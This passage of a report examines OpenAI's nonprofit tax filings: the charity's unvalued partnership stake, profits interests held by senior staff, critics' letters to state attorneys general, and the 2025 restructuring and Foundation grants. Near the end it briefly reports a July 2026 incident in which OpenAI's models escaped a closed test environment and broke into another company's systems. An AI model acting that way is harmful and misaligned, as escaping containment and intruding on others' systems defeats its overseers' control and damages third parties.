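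### An interest with no book value

The nonprofit did not list its most valuable asset, its stake in OpenAI LP, on its balance sheet. In its 2022 return, it wrote that it "holds a limited partnership interest in OpenAI LP" but entered "N/A" for its percentage of ownership and zero for its share of the partnership's income and assets. Cash made up 88% of its $18.8 million in total assets, and the rest was prepaid expenses, office improvements and money owed by an affiliate. It reported no investments that year, or in 2020 and 2023.

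Ordinary accounting may explain all of this. A balance sheet generally records this kind of investment at cost, with later adjustments, rather than at market value. The charity exchanged the laboratory's assets, which probably had little book value, for its interest in the partnership. If the charity then deducted a share of the partnership's early losses, the entry could have reached zero, where such deductions normally stop. This would fit the unexplained loss of $1.67 million in 2019.

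Accountants don't normally record a right like the charity's claim on profits above the caps until those profits exist. Because of that right, the charity's share of the profits would have been tiny at first and could have become very large later, so "N/A" is also a defensible answer.

So the blank lines are not evidence that OpenAI hid an asset. But they are no evidence that the interest was worth nothing, either. In the 2025 recapitalization the charity received about 26% of the for-profit's equity. From the returns for 2020, 2022 and 2023, a reader could not have learned:

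- which assets the charity had contributed, or what they were worth
- how large its investment interest was
- how much profit the business had to make before the charity's claim above the caps paid anything
- what an independent valuer would have paid for that claim.

The unpublished consolidated accounts might have resolved some of these questions. For 2024, the charity reported that it had no audited accounts of its own and that no consolidated audited accounts covered it.

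### The profits interests

Senior staff had stakes in the for-profit too, but OpenAI, Inc. at first reported that they didn't. Charities report on Schedule J whether any of the directors, officers and top earners listed in the return took part in an equity-based pay arrangement at the charity or a related organisation. OpenAI, Inc. answered no for 2020. In a note to its Schedule J for 2022, it wrote that a related organisation had been granting profits interests since 2019, and that nine of the people listed in the 2020 return had participated that year.

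| Year | Listed people with profits interests |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 |
| 2020 | 9 |
| 2021 | 6 |
| 2022 | 4 |
| 2023 | 3 |

A profits interest gives its holder a share of a partnership's future growth. If the partnership were liquidated on the day of the grant, the holder would get nothing, so OpenAI reported a liquidation value of $0. That value may have led to the mistake, since whoever filled in the form could have thought there was nothing to report. But a profits interest can become very valuable if the business grows, and this business grew enormously.

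The form asks filers who answer yes to name the participants and give the amounts. OpenAI, Inc. gave only the number of people and the $0. In 2020, 2022 and 2023, that number equals the number of listed employees, excluding Altman, who has said he held no equity, and Emmett Shear, who was chief executive for ten days in November 2023. If those employees were the people counted, the equity holders included Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, who sat on the charity's board while working for the business.

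The reported pay, which excludes the profits interests, looks modest. Sutskever received $1.9 million from the charity in 2016, but in 2020 he received $298,372, all from related organisations. Altman received $55,108. The profits interests quite possibly made up for the lower salaries, and a business that competes for researchers has good reason to offer them. They also gave some of the people who ran the charity a personal stake in the for-profit's growth, which readers of the 2020 return could not have learned from it.

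For 2020 and 2022, OpenAI, Inc. reported that a committee of disinterested directors had set top salaries using data on comparable jobs. For 2023, it answered no to the question about independent review of pay and explained that a related organisation paid or reimbursed the compensation of its chief executives and other officers.

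## How did journalists, critics and coalitions use the filings?

OpenAI, Inc.'s returns became news in December 2023, a few weeks after its board fired Altman and he came back. Since then, critics have accused OpenAI of hiding its finances, doing little charity, and letting investors and staff profit from charitable assets. The returns are good evidence of secrecy but weaker evidence for the other accusations. The campaigners who wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware hardly used the grant figures.

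### Secrecy

CNBC reported that the charity had revenue of $44,485 for 2022, almost all of it from investments, while private investors valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Arm Showed Revenue of $45,000 Last Year* reproduces a long extract. Both numbers are right, but the revenue is the charity's alone and the valuation is for the business under it, so the contrast proves very little. Thad Calabrese, a professor of nonprofit finance at New York University, made the better point in the CNBC article that nobody can get a full picture of such a group without consolidated accounts.

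CNBC also reported that OpenAI did not have to give California audited accounts for 2022 because the charity's revenue was under $2 million, and that it had last filed with the state for 2017. California requires an audit for any year in which a charity's gross revenue, excluding government grants, reaches $2 million, and gives the public a right to see the audited accounts. The threshold would also explain the lack of a filing for 2021, but not for 2018, 2019 or 2020, when revenue was $50.0 million, $31.9 million and $3.5 million. OpenAI, Inc. crossed the threshold again in 2023, with revenue of $5.4 million.

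CNBC's claim about 2017 can't be true of all filings, because OpenAI's lawyers later cited a renewal report that OpenAI sent to the attorney general in November 2020. CNBC probably meant audited accounts. California also requires yearly reports from much smaller charities. According to the state's notice in OpenAI's registration papers, any organisation with $25,000 in receipts or assets must also send in its Form 990.

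OpenAI, Inc. may have given California no audited accounts after 2017, or the state may have received some and not posted them. A lack of audits would not explain every missing year, because OpenAI, Inc. reconciled its 2018 return to audited accounts and reported that consolidated audits covered it for 2020 and 2023. Giving the state a consolidated audit would have exposed the finances of the business, which OpenAI had an obvious commercial reason to avoid.

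WIRED found a clearer contradiction. Since its founding, OpenAI had told the IRS that anyone could see its governing documents, financial statements and conflict-of-interest rules. When WIRED asked for them in December 2023, OpenAI replied that its policy had changed and supplied only a narrow financial statement that left out most of its operations, according to RightsTech's *OpenAI Quietly Scrapped a Promise to Disclose Key Documents to the Public* (2024). Spokesperson Niko Felix said the policy had changed since 2022 and now matched normal industry practice, according to Contxto's *OpenAI Reverses Transparency Pledge, Denies Access to Key Documents* (2024).

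This criticism seems fair. Federal law doesn't generally require a charity to publish these documents, but OpenAI had offered them on a form that its officers signed under penalty of perjury. OpenAI had dropped the offer by the 2023 return, which Altman signed ten months after WIRED's article, so the form at least matched its practice by then.

WIRED then got similar refusals from two other nonprofits linked to Altman, according to LeadingAge Ohio. One was UBI Charitable, which had received OpenAI, Inc.'s $10 million gift. The other was OpenResearch, which was studying monthly payments to lower-income households and may well have run the basic income study that OpenAI, Inc. listed among its charitable work. The recipients' own tax returns are therefore almost the only source for tracing the $10 million.

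Some audited figures for the business eventually came out, though not through a tax return. The writer Ed Zitron published parts of OpenAI's 2025 accounts, and the Financial Times verified them. They showed revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to *OpenAI, adding it up* by capefearadvisors.

### The letters to the attorneys general

Public Citizen's president, Robert Weissman, opened the group's campaign in January 2024 with *Letter to California Attorney General on OpenAI’s Nonprofit Status*. A coalition of California foundations, charities and labour groups, led by the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity, followed a year later and became known as EyesOnOpenAI. It set out its case in *Coalition Request for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), then at greater length in *Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable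 Nature* (2025), both from the San Francisco Foundation. According to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025), the petition was a formal step that required the attorney general, Rob Bonta, to respond.

Not For Private Gain wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in the same month. Its signatories included Page Hedley, a former OpenAI policy and ethics adviser, and nine other former employees, with support from three Nobel laureates, according to Value The Markets' *Ex-OpenAI workers ask California and Delaware AGs to block for-profit conversion*. They based their argument on the charity's articles of incorporation and the OpenAI Charter. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* followed in September 2025.

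This is how Public Citizen and the coalition used the returns in four of these documents:

| Document | Taken from the returns | Main request |
|---|---|---|
| Weissman, January 2024 | About $18.5 million in assets (2022) | Investigate, and dissolve the charity if warranted |
| San Francisco Foundation letter, January 2025 | OpenAI's address in California | Investigate, and block the restructuring until charitable assets are safe |
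| San Francisco Foundation petition, April 2025 | Almost $50 million in donations and an account of the charity's work (2018), and the address | Make a full accounting, and move assets worth at least $97.4 billion to independent charities |
| Public Citizen, September 2025 | No figures | Reject the new plan, or pay independent charities |

None of the four complains that the charity's grants were small. Weissman cited the $18.5 million mainly to argue that the charity's control of the business, and its claim on profits above the investors' caps, were worth far more than the assets on its balance sheet. He wrote that a buyer would pay extra for control, and even more for the freedom to put profit ahead of the mission.

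The coalition used the 2018 return to show that OpenAI, Inc. had been a real charity. It pointed to the donations and to the research, Charter and congressional testimony that OpenAI described in the return. On this basis, it argued that a charitable trust covered everything the laboratory had when OpenAI moved it into the for-profit in 2019, including its staff and intellectual property. The small grants of later years would have added nothing to that argument.

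Citing the grant figures might even have weakened the coalition's case, because a critic who measures the charity by its grants comes close to accepting that grants are its real work and that the AI business is separate. The coalition wanted to establish the opposite. It also wrote that it was unclear how much of the $1 billion pledged in 2015 had arrived, but adding up the returns would have shown $130.5 million for 2016–2019.

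The campaigns also had different goals. The coalition wanted charitable assets transferred from OpenAI to independent control, while Not For Private Gain wanted the nonprofit to keep its legal power over the business. Its members feared what would happen if a company without that restraint built AI that outperforms people.

OpenAI's lawyers replied to the coalition in May 2025 with *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025). They argued that developing safe AGI is itself the charitable work, and that the nonprofit does it through the business it controls. As an example, they cited free access to ChatGPT, which had more than 500 million users. They also listed giving by the wider enterprise, including a $50 million commitment to 15 research institutions. That commitment is almost four times what the nonprofit itself granted in 2019–2023, but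 it includes computing and access to OpenAI's models as well as cash.

This is a good answer to anyone who counts only grants, but it depends on the nonprofit really controlling the business. The critics' best evidence that it didn't is what happened in November 2023. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman lost their seats after Microsoft offered to hire OpenAI's staff and nearly all employees backed him. OpenAI's lawyers said that no evidence showed the employees had acted for money, and that the board was stronger afterward, with five new independent directors within months.

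Experts on nonprofits have not consistently sided with OpenAI or its critics. The coalition quotes three law professors, Ellen Aprill, Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz, who wrote that OpenAI had "painstakingly structured" the 2019 arrangement to protect the charity's status. They also concluded from the board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman that he, not the board, seemed to be in charge. Calabrese told CNBC that OpenAI didn't really need a nonprofit and could give up nonprofit status, as some Blue Cross health insurers had done in the 1990s. The critics cite the same insurers to show what such a change should cost. In California, Blue Cross had to fund two foundations with more than $3 billion.

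### Private benefit

Reporters looking for private gain in the returns have mostly found salaries. Fortune (2024) reported from the 2023 return that Altman earned $76,001, Sutskever $322,201 and Shear, the interim chief executive, $3,720. These salaries are among the least useful numbers in the return for finding private gain, because they leave out profits interests. OpenAI had disclosed in a note to its 2022 return that senior staff had been receiving profits interests since 2019. The disclosure would have helped the coalition argue that staff with money at stake had overruled the board, but the coalition did not cite it in its petition.

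The coalition took its profit figures from press reports. It said Microsoft would receive 75% of the profits until it recovered its $13 billion, then 49% up to a cap of about $92 billion, while the nonprofit would get 2%. OpenAI, Inc. had entered "N/A" for its own percentage in the 2022 return, so critics had no official number to quote.

A charity can legally create private benefits, so the San Francisco Foundation petition argues that investors had become OpenAI's main beneficiaries. It cites a 1979 case in which the US Tax Court found that a nonprofit, Est of Hawaii, was simply an instrument to subsidise for-profit corporations. OpenAI's lawyers responded by pointing to the Mozilla Foundation, which controls the company that makes the Firefox browser. The comparison is limited because the foundation owns all of that company and does not share its profits with outside investors.

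OpenAI's lawyers gave details of the 2019 transfer that were not in the returns. They wrote that the board had obtained an independent valuation of the assets, and that the charity received a capped equity stake of equal value as well as its claim on profits above the caps. They did not disclose the figure. If the valuation was sound, the charity received fair value for its laboratory, at least at 2019 prices.

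The coalition also argued that OpenAI should have reported the transfer to California's attorney general. OpenAI's lawyers said it had, citing the November 2020 renewal report, which came 20 months after OpenAI announced the partnership. California's rule requires notice before a charity transfers substantially all its assets, so a later report would not satisfy it. The two sides disagreed about how far California law applied to a Delaware charity.

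OpenAI had reported its changes of structure on its federal returns, as the nonprofit lawyer Andrew Steinberg told the Associated Press in October 2024. This undercuts any claim that OpenAI hid the partnership from the IRS, but doesn't settle whether the partnership gave too much to private parties. ABC News reports that experts generally thought OpenAI had gone to great lengths to comply, but that some lawyers wondered whether it had reached the limits of what a nonprofit may do with a for-profit.

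Musk raised related questions in his 2024 lawsuit, in which the two sides disputed whether his donations had created a charitable trust he could enforce. The returns were of limited help because the public copies omit donors' names. In April 2025 California refused to let Musk sue on the state's behalf and left questions about the tax exemption to the IRS. The case went to trial in 2026, and in May the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the finding, so the court did not decide whether OpenAI had misused charitable assets. Musk said he would appeal.

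Anyone can complain to the IRS about a charity, but privacy law generally stops the agency from revealing whether it investigated. OpenAI, Inc. was still filing as a tax-exempt charity in November 2025, so no complaint had led the IRS to revoke its exemption by then.

### The 2025 restructuring and the grants since

By January 2025, California was asking OpenAI how it planned to move assets out of the nonprofit, according to The Markup (2025). Meta, a competitor, had also urged California Attorney General Rob Bonta to stop the conversion, arguing that start-ups would otherwise have nonprofit tax status until they began to make money. In May, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control, which Fortune (2025) described as backing down. OpenAI's lawyers said the board had decided after consulting civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

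The returns played a part in this, though little of it can be traced. Weissman cited the 2022 return and CNBC's article in his first letter, and the coalition cited the 2018 return in the petition that OpenAI's lawyers answered. Their 13-page reply discusses no figures from Form 990. The critics' letters probably influenced OpenAI, given what its lawyers said about civic leaders, but the letters relied mostly on the charity's legal purpose, the events of November 2023 and the value of the business.

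The attorneys general accepted a revised plan in October 2025, under which the nonprofit received about 26% of the for-profit's equity and kept the power to appoint its board. Not For Private Gain counts 20 requirements that the attorneys general can enforce. It also compares the new structure with the old one, and concludes that the nonprofit kept a majority-independent board and the commitments in the Charter but lost the right to govern AGI once OpenAI develops it.

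The Chronicle of Philanthropy valued the Foundation at $130 billion, most of it in OpenAI shares. That is well above the coalition petition's minimum of $97.4 billion, a figure taken from a bid by Musk and other investors. When OpenAI was proposing a $100 billion stake, Public Citizen argued that the payment should instead match the value investors gained when OpenAI removed the caps on their profits. That value is the difference between the company's $500 billion valuation and what it would be worth with the caps in place. This is a sensible way to price what the nonprofit gave up, though any estimate of the capped value would be largely guesswork.

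The charity's giving has grown since. OpenAI said in October 2025 that the Foundation would commit $25 billion to health and to protection against AI's risks. In December the Foundation announced $40.5 million in grants, three times what the charity gave in 2019–2023, and in March 2026 it said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. The December grants equaled about 0.03% of the Foundation's $130 billion stake in OpenAI. A private foundation with that much in investment assets would have to pay out around $6.5 billion a year, but the Foundation is a public charity, so that requirement does not apply to it. Shares in an unlisted company are also hard to turn into grants.

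More giving has not satisfied the critics, because most of them wanted the nonprofit to be independent of the business. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, the two boards largely overlap. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation said this "does not speak to independent decision-making". Public Citizen had warned before the deal that a grant-maker under OpenAI's influence would serve the company's interests.

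Not For Private Gain (2026) calls the restructuring "a major loss for the public", though it says the nonprofit kept a critical responsibility. It describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 as the most significant test of the new arrangement so far. In that incident, OpenAI's models escaped a closed test environment and broke into at least one other company's systems.

In 2026 EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to reopen the agreement. According to the Economic Security Project, the coalition wants an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sells shares to the public, and a review of whether the Foundation has kept its commitments. The coalition now relies on newer evidence than the tax returns, including material from Musk's lawsuit. Russell reported for The Sacramento Bee that it has also asked Bonta to investigate OpenAI's contract with the chipmaker Cerebras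 Systems, which it describes as self-dealing by senior leaders. In July, critics wrote in Fortune (2026) that California's investigation was continuing.
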